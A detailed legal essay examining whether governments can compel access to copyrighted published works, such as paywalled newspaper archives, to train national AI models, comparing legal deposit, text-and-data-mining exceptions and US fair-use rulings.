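# Could States Compel Access to Published Data for National AI Programs?

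## What a state would have to compel: a copy, permission, or both

Published data are works made available to the public, free or for payment, such as books, newspapers, journals and websites. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on enormous quantities of these works. Copyright covers most of the modern ones, and many of the better edited ones are behind paywalls. Some governments now run national AI programs, which are state-funded or state-directed efforts to build or supply civilian or military AI models. Like private developers, these governments need text that other people own. But a government, unlike a company, can change the law or use its existing powers of compulsion.

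One reason a state might want the text is to train models that work well in its languages. A model does well in a language only if its training material contains enough of it. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) reports that Meta raised the share of non-English text while training its Llama 3 models to improve their performance in other languages. Where a language has few speakers, a commercial developer may never earn back the cost of doing this, so the work falls to the state or a national library.

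Dependence on foreign suppliers is another worry, because a model comes with its maker's restrictions. Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States’s Greatest Hurdle*, give the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. They argue for training on copyrighted text because of rivalry with China, and say the stakes include wealth, military strength and cultural influence.

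States also collect other kinds of data under other laws. Personal data, such as medical records, fall under privacy law. The state already holds official data, such as a ministry's statistics, but has to release them in usable form. Companies can often invoke confidentiality or trade secrecy to protect unpublished data, such as logs of their customers' chats. The Chinese measures that Hwang and Levine describe, including an October 2024 declaration that the state would open public data to developers, deal largely with official data, so they are weak evidence that any state has compelled publishers to provide access. A newspaper can hold both published data, such as articles that name many people, and unpublished data, such as its list of subscribers.

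### How a model learns from text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These numbers start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first. Before training, software cuts each text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each token a number, because the network can only process numbers. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

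The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates the next step with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*. After the words "There are few", the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The next word in Austen's text is "people", so the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make "people" more likely after those words. It repeats this for the rest of the sentence and the rest of the training text. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. Training lowers the average error over all the text. The result is a file of numbers that the model uses to produce grammatical and often factual text, although nobody entered grammar or facts as rules.

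Developers call this stage pre-training. Shorter rounds of post-training then adapt the model to particular tasks or make it better at following instructions. Pre-training takes far more text, and developers would use most of a newspaper archive at that stage.

Before any of this starts, developers do a good deal of copying to assemble the corpus. They download web pages in bulk, often from Common Crawl, a free repository of more than 250 billion pages. They also buy licences from publishers. Some have taken books from pirate libraries; one collection, Books3, held 196,640 books from an unauthorised source. Publishers suing the AI company Cohere allege that it bypassed their paywalls. Developers often describe their material as "publicly available", but the Copyright Office points out that this does not mean "authorized".

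### The reproduction right

Copyright does not stop anyone from learning facts. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, applied this principle to news in November 2026. Press publishers' special right under EU law protects an article's wording but not the news it reports, according to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion. A civil servant could read a newspaper archive and put every fact in it into a memorandum, but software cannot process the archive without copying it, and the law reserves copying to the rights holder.

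Only rights holders in the EU may authorise "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction by any means". Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, quotes this wording from the directive and concludes that training involves acts of reproduction. American law grants a similar exclusive right. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, developers make copies covered by that right when they download works, convert them to another format, and move them to the fast storage that training requires. Training also creates temporary copies of the text in batches, though whether these last long enough to infringe depends on the hardware and software. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo an infringement.

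By default, a developer needs permission, either through a licence from the rights holder or through an exception in the law. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional lawyers, starts from the same default for EU law and considers the legality of training, the finished model and its output separately.

### Memorised passages

If a finished model's weights contain copies of protected works, everyone who copies the weights also copies those works. This matters to any state that plans to publish its model or give it to schools and companies.

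*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes two terms that litigants often confuse. Memorisation means that a piece of training text is stored in some form in the weights, and extraction means that the model reproduces the text in its output. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which he made up to be grammatical but meaningless, illustrates how memorisation can be measured. In research that the Copyright Office cites, Llama 3 was given "Colorless" and put the probability of "green" at 20% and of each later word above 90%, so it would complete the sentence more than one time in seven. A match of five famous words proves little by itself, since researchers usually want at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they rule out coincidence.

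Much longer matches exist. Cooper reports that he and his colleagues extracted the entire first Harry Potter novel, more than 300 pages, from Llama 3.1 70B. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books and found that memorisation varied by book and by model. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models. Meta has pointed to a study in which one model had memorised only about 1% of its training data, but that model was trained on over 200 million documents.

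Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, and developers often repeat the sources they value most. A ministry that did this with a newspaper archive would probably raise the chance that its model could reproduce articles from it.

Courts disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, compare a Munich court's finding that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics with an English court's finding that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained no copy of the pictures at issue. They expect judges to settle on a practical test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work without much trouble. Lemley has represented AI companies in such suits, but even under this test Llama 3.1 70B would probably count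 as containing Harry Potter. If the prediction is right, a state with permission to train a model might still lack permission to distribute it.

### A ministry and a newspaper

Suppose a ministry wants to train a national model on a newspaper's paywalled archive, and the publisher refuses. The ministry lacks a complete, bulk copy of the articles in a form that software can process. An ordinary subscription only lets a reader open them one at a time. The ministry also lacks permission to make the further copies that training involves, and obtaining either the copy or the permission would not give it the other.

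The EU shows how a developer can have permission but no copy. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the analysis of works by computer, and in Szpunar's view it generally allows the training of language models. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule, and he thinks they should not answer the training questions in this case. The exception covers only "lawfully accessible works". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar treats getting round a paywall as unlawful access when he discusses chatbots that fetch news articles live. He was not discussing training there, but it is hard to see why the same act would be lawful when done to build a training corpus. Our ministry could therefore have the legal right to mine the archive but lack access to it.

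When publishers must deposit a copy of every issue with a national library, the state already has the text, but nobody has given permission to train AI models on it.

An American judge drew a similar line. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. The lawful purpose of training did not excuse the piracy. It is uncertain how far American developers can rely on the ruling about training. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that *Bartz* and a parallel decision about Meta depended on the evidence in each case. Another trial court had already rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, a firm that copied the publisher Thomson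 Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing research tool. A federal appeals court later ruled against Ross too but insisted that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* explains.

### From permission to requisition

The mildest step a state can take is to permit training by law. Hwang and Levine want the US Congress, or preferably the courts, to affirm that developers may train on publicly available data. Such a rule would not require publishers to do anything, but they may well call it compulsion because they could no longer refuse permission or charge for it. The rule would change little in the newspaper case, because the publisher could keep its articles behind the paywall.

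Paying for a licence does not compel the rights holder, and taxpayers bear the cost. One contract can also provide both the files and the right to train on them, which most statutory routes do not. But the publisher in our case has refused, and a larger offer may not change its mind.

A state can respond by imposing a compulsory licence, under which the law grants permission, usually sets the payment, and removes the rights holder's power to refuse. This compulsion is limited because the licence lets the ministry copy the archive but does not require anyone to hand it over. Unless the law adds that requirement, the ministry must still find a copy, perhaps through a subscription or in a library.

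A duty to deliver copies falls on whoever has the files. This is usually the publisher, but it might be a database company or even an AI developer that collected the text years ago. The authors may lose nothing at this stage and may not hear of it. Delivery alone gives the ministry an archive it can store but no right to train on it, so the legislature would have to write that right into the same statute or find it in another.

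Requisition, the forced acquisition or use of private property or services for a public need, is the strongest measure, but it can still leave a state with a copy and no permission to reproduce it. Owning a copy of a work is different from owning the copyright in it. A state that seized the newspaper's servers would have everything stored on them but would still need a legal basis for each further copy. It would have that basis only if its requisition power extended to intangible rights or another rule excused copying by the government. Even then, the publisher may not hold the rights to the whole archive, because freelance writers and news agencies may have kept the rights in what they supplied. A rule that excuses copying by a ministry also does not necessarily excuse copying by the university or company that the ministry hires to build the model.

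## Legal deposit: the existing duty to hand over published works

Many states already require publishers to give copies of their works to designated libraries, a statutory duty called legal deposit. Its purpose is to preserve the country's published record. A library in Scotland has been entitled to copies since 1710, according to the National Library of Scotland, and the first US copyright statute, of 1790, included a deposit rule. Legal deposit can compel an unwilling publisher to hand over a newspaper's text, which a copyright exception cannot do. But legislators restricted what libraries may do with the copies so that they would not compete with sales, and these restrictions now also limit AI training.

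### Who delivers, and who pays

Under the *Legal Deposit Libraries Act 2003*, anyone who publishes a work in Britain must deliver a copy "at his own expense". The British Library is entitled to every printed work within a month of publication. Five other libraries (the national libraries of Scotland and Wales, and the university libraries of Oxford, Cambridge and Trinity College Dublin) are entitled to any they request. A library that does not get its copy can ask a court to order delivery. If an order would be inappropriate, the court can instead make the publisher pay up to the cost of remedying the failure.

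*The Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013* extended the duty to digital works, except films, sound recordings, and anything published before April 2013. When a publisher issues substantially the same work in print and online, it owes only the print edition unless it agrees otherwise with the library. The library may therefore receive a newspaper only on paper, which someone has to scan before software can process it.

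Norway's law is more useful to a model builder. *Lovvedtak 88* (2015), an amendment by the Norwegian parliament (Stortinget), covers both physical and digital documents and allows the state to demand up to seven copies. The National Library of Norway normally asks for three copies of a physical publication, according to its *Legal deposit* page. The amendment also lets the library demand digital source files, such as the files a newspaper sends to its printer. These files are better for AI than paper copies because they contain the text without scanning errors.

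American law enforces legal deposit with fines. In *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Merrick B. Garland*, Chief Judge Srinivasan (2023) explains that section 407 of the Copyright Act requires whoever owns the copyright, or the exclusive right to publish, to deposit two copies with the Library of Congress within three months of publication. One copy is enough for most literary works. An owner who does not comply within three months of a written demand owes up to $250 per work plus the retail price, and a further $2,500 if the refusal is wilful or repeated. The Copyright Office demanded 27,847 titles between fiscal year 2013 and early fiscal year 2019. Publishers have to deposit electronic-only journals and books only when the Office asks for them.

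France and Germany also fine publishers who do not comply. The maximum fine is €75,000 for deliberate evasion under the French heritage code and €10,000 under Germany's law on its national library. German publishers deliver copies at their own cost, but the library can contribute to the production costs of a printed work if giving away copies would be an unreasonable burden.

### Websites and paywalls

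Libraries collect most websites with a harvester, a program that requests pages and stores what the server sends back. British law treats the server's automatic response as the publisher's delivery. The library must send its requests from an internet address set aside for the purpose. If the pages are behind a login, the library must give the publisher a month's written notice, after which a request for the login page counts as a request for the works behind it. The library must use any login details the publisher supplies, and only for this purpose. A publisher that supplied none would presumably be in breach of its duty, and the library could go to court.

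The Norwegian amendment lets the library collect Norwegian material that is generally available online and make the necessary copies regardless of the Copyright Act. The library may not collect password-protected documents unless the deposit duty would have applied to them in another format. This exception seems to cover a paywalled news article, since the newspaper would have to deposit the same article if it printed it.

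In *Digital Cultural Heritage* (Oehlschläger and Wenzel, 2025), a collection of papers from European national libraries, Minna Karvonen writes that the libraries can save only a fraction of what people publish online. Publishers also change or delete pages without notice. A ministry that wanted a newspaper's full back catalogue would probably find gaps in what a library had harvested.

| Country | Printed works | Online works | Use of digital deposits |
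|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | One copy to the British Library within a month; other libraries on request | Libraries harvest sites, including pages behind logins after a month's notice | One terminal per work in each library; the library's own non-commercial research |
| Norway | Up to seven copies, normally three | The library harvests sites and can demand source files | Research and documentation, subject to copyright law |
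| United States | Two copies, but one for most literary works | Electronic-only journals and books, on demand | Two authorised users per work, on Library of Congress premises |
| France | Copies from publishers, printers and importers | Libraries harvest sites; an access code does not exempt the publisher | Accredited researchers at dedicated terminals |
| Germany | Two copies within a week | Publishers deliver one copy, or the library harvests openly accessible works | Mainly reading-room access; copyright law governs copying |

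### What a library may do with its copy

Section 7 of the British Act bars a deposit library, anyone acting on its behalf and its readers from using, copying, adapting, lending or transferring a digital deposit unless regulations permit it. Anyone who suffers a loss from a breach can sue. The ban on "using" applies even if the use involves only temporary copies, so a developer could not avoid it by arguing that training copies last a fraction of a second. Section 7 does not cover printed deposits, which a library may scan only if ordinary copyright law permits it.

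The 2013 regulations lift the ban for a few purposes. Readers may view a digital work on the library's premises, at one terminal at a time, starting seven days after delivery. If this would unreasonably prejudice a copyright owner's interests, the owner can ask the library to withhold the work for up to three years, and can renew the request. A researcher with a non-commercial purpose can obtain copies, but normally on paper and only one article from each issue of a periodical, which is too restrictive for assembling a training corpus.

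The exception that might help is for "the deposit library's own non-commercial research", which can be on any subject. The British Library could argue that training an experimental model is such research. The Act counts the temporary copies that a use requires as part of that use, so the training run itself might be lawful. But a developer also needs a lasting corpus to clean, convert and store for later runs, and the Act treats making lasting copies as a separate activity. The regulations allow the library to make them for certain purposes, such as preservation and access for visually impaired readers, but not to build a training corpus. Passing on the finished model might be unlawful too. Section 7 covers copies of a deposit "at any remove", so if people could extract deposited articles from the model, a court might decide that the library had transferred the articles along with it.

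American rules for electronic deposits also deal with reading and do not mention computer analysis, so a library that wanted to train a model would have to rely on general copyright law. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Access to electronic works* (2018), only two authorised users may open a work at a time, and they must be on the Library of Congress's premises, though staff can connect from elsewhere for their duties. Authorised users include the library's staff and contractors, registered researchers, and members of Congress and their staff. The library may not put the works on the public internet without the rights holders' permission. The Copyright Office began a rulemaking on access in 2023 and had not closed it by July 2026.

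French law lets the library copy deposited works when this is necessary for collection, preservation or on-site reading. AI training is none of these, so another part of copyright law would have to permit it.

Norway has gone further than the others. A regulation under its Copyright Act lets the National Library use its collections, expressly including deposited works, as the basis for language corpora for research. *Endringer i åndsverkloven mv* (2026), a bill from the Norwegian culture ministry (Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet), explains that the regulation covers digital copies and derived versions, such as text with word classes marked. The regulation is meant to enlarge Språkbanken, the library's collection of material for language technology. Norwegian law therefore gives the library both copies of works and some permission to process them. However, the permission is for research,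 and the regulation mentions corpora but not models.

Norway's web archive has further restrictions. Under the 2015 amendment, researchers must apply to read pages at special terminals in the library if the pages contain little-known personal information and have no responsible editor. People can ask the library to restrict or delete some material about themselves, such as information that went online by mistake. The library can remove a file from the archive, but it has no simple way to remove the same text from a model already trained on it.

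Few libraries seem to have a settled policy on AI, but the National Library of Norway has taken a position. In comments on the EU's copyright directive, it argued that the research and documentation provisions of the deposit law should also cover text and data mining. It suggested letting outsiders train models on platforms inside institutions such as itself, with the processors close to the data, so that the works never leave the building. It reasoned that developers can gather enough English from the open web but need library collections for a language as small as Norwegian. In its experience, those collections make it possible to build systems as good as the best English ones. The argument is serious, but the library would gain a larger role under its own proposal.

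Across Europe the discussion is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the Conference of European National Librarians (CENL) asked each national library how its text datasets relate to commercial and non-commercial AI models. The answers were to be used in a white paper on creating, governing and reusing such datasets, according to CENL's *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026).

### The newspaper in Britain and Norway

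In Britain, deposit libraries may already have much of the newspaper archive that the ministry in the earlier example wants. The British Library receives the printed issues and has been able to harvest the website since 2013. But a publisher that deposits the print edition need not also supply a digital version of it. It also has no duty to deliver older online articles, although the libraries may copy them from the internet themselves.

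The ministry cannot collect the digital copies itself, because a library may transfer them only to other deposit libraries, apart from a narrow arrangement for a Scottish law library. A civil servant with a library card could open the articles one at a time, as any reader can. The ministry might instead ask the British Library to train the model, because the library's rights extend to contractors who act on its behalf. But the project would then have to be the library's own non-commercial research, which is hard to say of a model that a ministry has ordered for use across government. The copyright exception for non-commercial mining might not allow the training either, since section 7 is a separate prohibition. British law therefore does not give the state permission to train on the copies it receives.

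The Norwegian ministry would have more success working through the National Library. The library can demand the newspaper's print files and probably collect the paywalled pages, and it can turn both into a research corpus without the publisher's consent. Its authority to give the corpus to the ministry or help build a model for everyday public services is much less clear.

A university could instead seek permission from the culture ministry, which can authorise teaching and research institutions to copy works for research. The copying must not spread the works against the rights holder's interests or conflict with the rights holder's own exploitation of them. Our publisher would object that a model can reproduce articles and draw readers away from its site. That objection would be stronger against a public chatbot than against a model that stays in a laboratory.

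### Valancourt Books v. Garland

A more basic question in American law is whether the state may demand a copy without paying for it. Valancourt Books publishes rare and out-of-print fiction from its founder's home in Richmond, Virginia, and prints each book when a customer orders it. In June 2018 the Copyright Office demanded copies of 341 titles and warned of fines. Valancourt replied that compliance would cost more than $2,500, which it could not afford, and offered to sell the books to the government at cost. The Office dropped the titles that were entirely in the public domain but still demanded copies of 240.

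Valancourt sued, and during the case the Office offered to accept electronic copies. Valancourt declined, partly because other small publishers would still face the same demands and partly because it had probably lost some of its files, including some in a burglary. A trial court ruled for the government in 2021, reasoning that publishers hand over copies in exchange for copyright protection. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in August 2023.

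The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If officials take possession of the property, the government must pay, and courts do not weigh the burden on the owner against the public benefit. Srinivasan, who wrote the opinion, applied this rule to books, relying on *Horne*, a Supreme Court case in which the government had required raisin growers to surrender part of their crop. The option of paying a fine made no difference, because the growers had that option too.

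There is an exception for voluntary exchanges. In *Monsanto*, an earlier case, the Supreme Court allowed the government to require trade secrets from a pesticide maker that wanted a licence to sell its products. The Valancourt dispute therefore depended on whether the publisher got anything in return for its books.

The court found that the publisher got nothing in exchange for its copies. Copyright arises automatically when an author writes something down, and an owner who ignores a deposit demand may have to pay a fine but keeps the copyright. Under the 1790 Act, authors had to deposit a copy to gain protection, and under the 1909 Act, they lost protection if they refused a demand. Congress removed that penalty in 1976 but kept the duty to deposit. Owners who deposit a copy when they register a work under Section 408 do gain advantages, including the ability to sue infringers.

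The government also argued that Valancourt could have avoided the demand by giving up its copyrights. The judges replied that nobody had told the publisher about this option. The Copyright Office's guidance mentioned only a procedure for recording an abandonment, which carried a $125 fee.

The decision covers only the way the Office applied section 407 to Valancourt, and only physical books, so much of deposit law still stands. The Congressional Research Service's *D.C. Circuit Finds Mandatory Copyright Deposit Requirement an Unconstitutional Taking* (2023) describes how Congress could restore the duty by rewarding deposit with a legal advantage such as higher damages, giving owners a formal way to abandon copyright, or paying for the copies. Paying need not be expensive, since Valancourt had offered its books at cost. But payment would buy only the copies. A right to train on them is separate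 property, and its protection depends on wider constitutional guarantees.

The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court. The Solicitor General wrote to the Speaker of the House (U.S. Department of Justice, *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Garland*, 2024) that the Copyright Office would accept electronic deposits and explain in its demand letters that the duty applies only to those who choose to keep their copyright. The Office would direct recipients with questions to public resources on how to abandon copyright for free. She also maintained that the ruling does not affect publishers who acquired their rights by contract, who receive most of the demands. That argument looks weak, because the court asked what an owner gains by depositing a copy, and a publisher with a contract gains no more than Valancourt did.

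The most important question for AI is whether the government can demand electronic copies, which the judges expressly left open. Such a demand might survive a legal challenge, because the court's reasoning depended on owners losing their books altogether, and a publisher that sends a file still has it. Registration is legally safer for the government. Publishers deposit about half a million works a year under section 408, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the U.S. Copyright Office notes that newspapers that register their issues in groups must submit them in digital form. The Library of Congress can thus obtain machine-readable text without compelling anyone, at least from newspapers that want the benefits of registration.

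### What an amendment would have to change

A state that wanted to train AI models on deposited works would have to make training a lawful purpose in its own right, because "research" may not cover a model for general use. It would need to authorise lasting copies as well as temporary ones. It would also have to let the library give the text to the developer, or let the developer train the model inside the library. If the state meant to publish the model, the law would have to deal with any passages the model had memorised. Legislators would also have to decide what publishers should be paid, if anything, because giving a library one copy costs most publishers little, but they can sell permission to train on a whole archive.

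A British minister could make many of these changes without a new Act of Parliament. Section 7 lets the Secretary of State permit any of the banned activities by regulation, and under section 8 the permitted activities do not infringe copyright. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations. Before making the 2013 regulations, the minister consulted publishers and concluded that their interests would not be unreasonably prejudiced. That conclusion would be much harder to defend for a national AI model. The power covers only libraries, their readers and people acting on the libraries' behalf. A regulation could let the British Library send files to a ministry, but the ministry would still need its own permission to copy them.

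Norway's government has proposed part of such a change. The Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet bill of March 2026 would write the EU's exceptions for text and data mining into the Copyright Act. Research and heritage institutions could copy works they can lawfully access and mine them for research, and rights holders could not refuse. Anyone else could mine works for any purpose unless the rights holder had opted out. Our publisher would certainly opt out, so the ministry would still have to work through the library or a research body. The library told the government it expected the provisions to become the copyright basis for its language technology work. Norway's defence research institute, with the defence ministry's support, called the provisions especially interesting and asked whether they cover the development of generative models.

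In a submission to parliament in June 2026, while a committee was considering the bill, the composers' association Norsk Komponistforening (2026) objected that the bill's definition of mining does not separate analysis that helps researchers from analysis that trains generative AI. Unlike the bill, a motion that members of parliament had proposed in the same session, Stortinget's *Representantforslag 249 S*, would require consent before anyone trains AI on copyrighted works.

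Norway had a similar argument before generative AI existed. The government planned to widen digital access to deposited works for research, and Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of authors and publishers, objected. It said the plan would reduce rights holders' sales because it would mainly affect recent works, which people can still buy. Kopinor also argued that such a change belongs in copyright law, where legislators would have to test it against international treaties, rather than in a law about preserving documents.

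## Copyright exceptions and fair use: permission without delivery

Copyright exceptions can let a state copy works for computer analysis without the rights holder's permission, which deposit law usually does not allow, but they do not require publishers to supply the works. Legislators wrote the main text-and-data-mining exceptions between 2014 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and courts are still deciding how far they cover the training of language models. The United States has no such exception, so its developers rely on fair use, which courts assess case by case.

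### Mining rules in Europe and Asia

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 4 lets anyone copy works to mine them for any purpose, including profit, unless the rights holders have expressly opted out, which for online works they must normally do in a form that software can read. Article 3 lets research organisations and heritage institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out of Article 3 or forbid the copying by contract, and they receive no payment for it. Both articles require lawful access, so the person copying must already have a legitimate way to reach the work, such as a subscription. The EU's AI Act of 2024 obliges the makers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which implies that these rules apply to AI training.

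Japan's law is more permissive. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows any use that is not meant to let people enjoy the thoughts or feelings a work expresses, and lists data analysis as an example. It applies equally to companies and universities. The article does not mention lawful access or give rights holders an opt-out. Its main limit is that the use must not unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. For example, Japan's culture agency says that if a database's owner sells it for data analysis, nobody may copy it for that purpose without paying. A newspaper that already licenses its archive to AI developers could make a similar argument against a ministry.

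Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 also covers commercial developers, and contracts cannot override it. It permits copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using a work as an example to improve how a program handles that type of data. This is a fair description of training. But the developer must have lawful access, and the statute uses circumventing a paywall as an example of unlawful access. The developer may share its copies only to verify results or for collaborative research, so a ministry could not simply give its corpus to a contractor.

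Britain's exception is much narrower. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, added in 2014, lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. Contracts cannot prohibit this copying, but the researcher may not transfer the copy without the copyright owner's permission. A civil service model might count as non-commercial, but it is hard to call it research once officials use it for everyday work.

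| Rule | Who may copy | Purpose | Can the rights holder block it? | Lawful access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and heritage institutions | Scientific research | No | Required |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Any | Yes, by opting out | Required |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone | Any use not aimed at enjoying the work's expression | No opt-out; the article is silent on contracts | Not mentioned |
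| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone | Computational data analysis, including commercial | No | Required |
| Britain, section 29A | Anyone | Non-commercial research | No | Required |

The British government considered going further. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, it favoured an exception, similar to Article 4, that would have covered commercial developers but let rights holders opt out. In March 2026 it announced that it would make no immediate change. According to *Training AI on copyrighted content is not infringing, says Trump administration*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, ministers saw no consensus between creators and AI developers and were unsure how their intervention would affect the market. They planned to gather more evidence. The decision left a British national program with section 29A and whatever licences it could buy.

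### Research bodies under Article 3

For a European state, Article 3 is more useful than Article 4, because any publisher that objects to a national model will opt out of Article 4. A ministry cannot rely on Article 3, since it is neither a research organisation nor a heritage institution, but the state funds many bodies that qualify. Publicly accessible libraries, museums and archives are heritage institutions. A research organisation's main goal must be research, or teaching that includes research. It must also either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises.

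These bodies may work with private partners and use their technology, so a national library could hire a company to help train the model. But the directive excludes organisations in which a company has decisive influence and gets preferential access to the results, so a state could not set up a research institute as a front for an AI developer it favours.

Besides works it subscribes to, an institution has lawful access to its own collections, to scans of books it acquired lawfully, and to pages that anyone can read online for free. It arguably also has lawful access to works it received under another statute. If so, a state could obtain copies through legal deposit and rely on Article 3 for permission to use them. French deposit law, for instance, does not allow copying for AI training, but France's version of Article 3 might. A publisher would reply that the deposit law restricts what the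 library may do with its copies, and that an exception for people with lawful access cannot remove those restrictions. The National Library of Norway, which expects to base its language work on the exception, seems to think that combining the two laws is sound.

Unlike British deposit law, Article 3 also solves the problem of lasting copies by letting the institution store its corpus securely and keep it for research, including to verify results. If a model remains in public use, researchers may need to check it for years, so the institution has a good argument for keeping the corpus that long. It could probably use the same files to train a second research model. It is less clear whether the institution could give the corpus to another research body, and Article 3 does not let it license the corpus to a company.

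Publishers still have some leverage. They may protect their servers with proportionate security measures, such as checking that requests come from a subscriber's internet address. Member states must ensure that technical locks do not stop an institution from using the exception, but this duty protects only institutions that already have lawful access. Publishers can also raise subscription prices or charge more to customers who mine, because the directive overrides contract terms that forbid mining but does not cap prices. Using the Article 3 exception can therefore be expensive, even though the copying itself is free.

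### Releasing the model

A national program needs a model that people can use outside the laboratory, and the directive's drafters gave little thought to such use. Planning to release a model should not disqualify the training as research, because public research bodies have a duty to share their results. A model trained on a national law library would interest courts, ministries and law firms as well as scholars.

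Whether the library may publish the model depends mainly on whether the model's weights contain memorised passages. If they do not, anyone could use the model, even commercially, even though the publishers had opted out of commercial mining. If they do, each download also copies those passages, and Article 3 permits copying only for research.

The Munich court that found song lyrics in OpenAI's models also held that the mining exception does not excuse such copies, because storing the lyrics goes beyond analysing them. A library that wants to publish a model therefore has a legal reason to remove duplicate texts before training and to test the weights for memorised passages before release. Some outputs could still infringe copyright even if the training was lawful, because a chatbot that reproduces a newspaper article makes a new copy.

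Companies could develop the released model further, but they could not use the library's corpus as freely as the library did. A company that adapts the model with its own data must respect opt-outs in that data, like any commercial developer. If it instead retrains the model on the library's newspapers, it makes new copies for a commercial purpose, so it must leave out every newspaper whose publisher opted out. The same applies to a library that turns its research model into a commercial service and keeps training it.

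Rights holders have good reason to dislike this arrangement, because an opt-out is worth much less if a public body can train on the reserved works and then give companies the result. The wording of Article 3 favours the library, since the exception concerns the copying and not the later use of what the library learned. But a court that thought the outcome unfair could read "scientific research" narrowly. It could also rely on the three-step test, the treaty limit on copyright exceptions, which the directive applies to Article 3.

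A Hamburg appeal court has given non-profit developers some encouragement. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled a public dataset of image links and descriptions. It downloaded one of the photographer Robert Kneschke's pictures to check that the description matched, and he sued. The court ruled that the mining exception covered LAION's work, according to *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), a survey by the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Companies have trained commercial image generators on LAION's datasets, so its role resembles that of a library preparing material from which others profit. The ruling is only a partial precedent, because LAION published links rather than copies and the court was not judging a finished model. The EU's highest court has yet to rule on Szpunar's view that the mining exceptions generally cover the training of language models.

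### Fair use in Bartz and Kadrey

American judges assessing fair use weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. The first and fourth usually matter most. A use is "transformative" if it has a new purpose or character instead of replacing the original, and the more transformative it is, the less a commercial motive counts against it. The doctrine does not depend on whether the copier is a university, and rights holders cannot formally opt out.

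In *Bartz*, Alsup judged each kind of copying separately, approving the training but not the pirated library. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, reports that he also allowed Anthropic to build a permanent digital library by scanning printed books it had bought, a holding that a state might find more useful. On this reasoning, a developer that buys a printed book can make a machine-readable file and train on it without asking the publisher. The claims about pirated books were heading for trial when the parties settled.

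Vince Chhabria, another judge of the same California court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that the record held no evidence of such harm. Meta therefore won, but Chhabria thought that developers would usually need to pay, because a model trained on books can flood the market with competing books even if it copies no sentence from the originals, which lawyers call market dilution. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the decision as finding that training is usually not fair use, but that Meta won because the authors' lawyers argued poorly.

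The judges also differed on piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use and found no justification for it. Chhabria found Meta's downloads fair because their purpose was training, but he left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them. If Alsup is right, an American agency that trained on books from a pirate site could lose a lawsuit even if the training was lawful. Under Chhabria's approach, the source matters less, but an agency whose model competed with the books would face more legal risk than under Alsup's.

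### The Justice Department's statement of interest

The Trump administration has taken the developers' side without asking Congress to change the law. In a March 2026 policy framework, the White House said it believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful, acknowledged that others disagree, and urged Congress to leave the question to the courts. Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objected that only rights holders with significant resources can sue, and only if they know that a developer used their works. The framework would not require developers to disclose which works they used.

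On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest giving the administration's view in the suits that the New York Times and others have brought against OpenAI. The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces the statement. Federal law lets the department "attend to the interests of the United States" in any pending case without the court's permission. The statement is advice and does not bind the judge, Sidney Stein, give OpenAI any right it lacked, or require any publisher to do anything. The department added that it was not claiming the government had authorised OpenAI's copying, which would make a different statute relevant.

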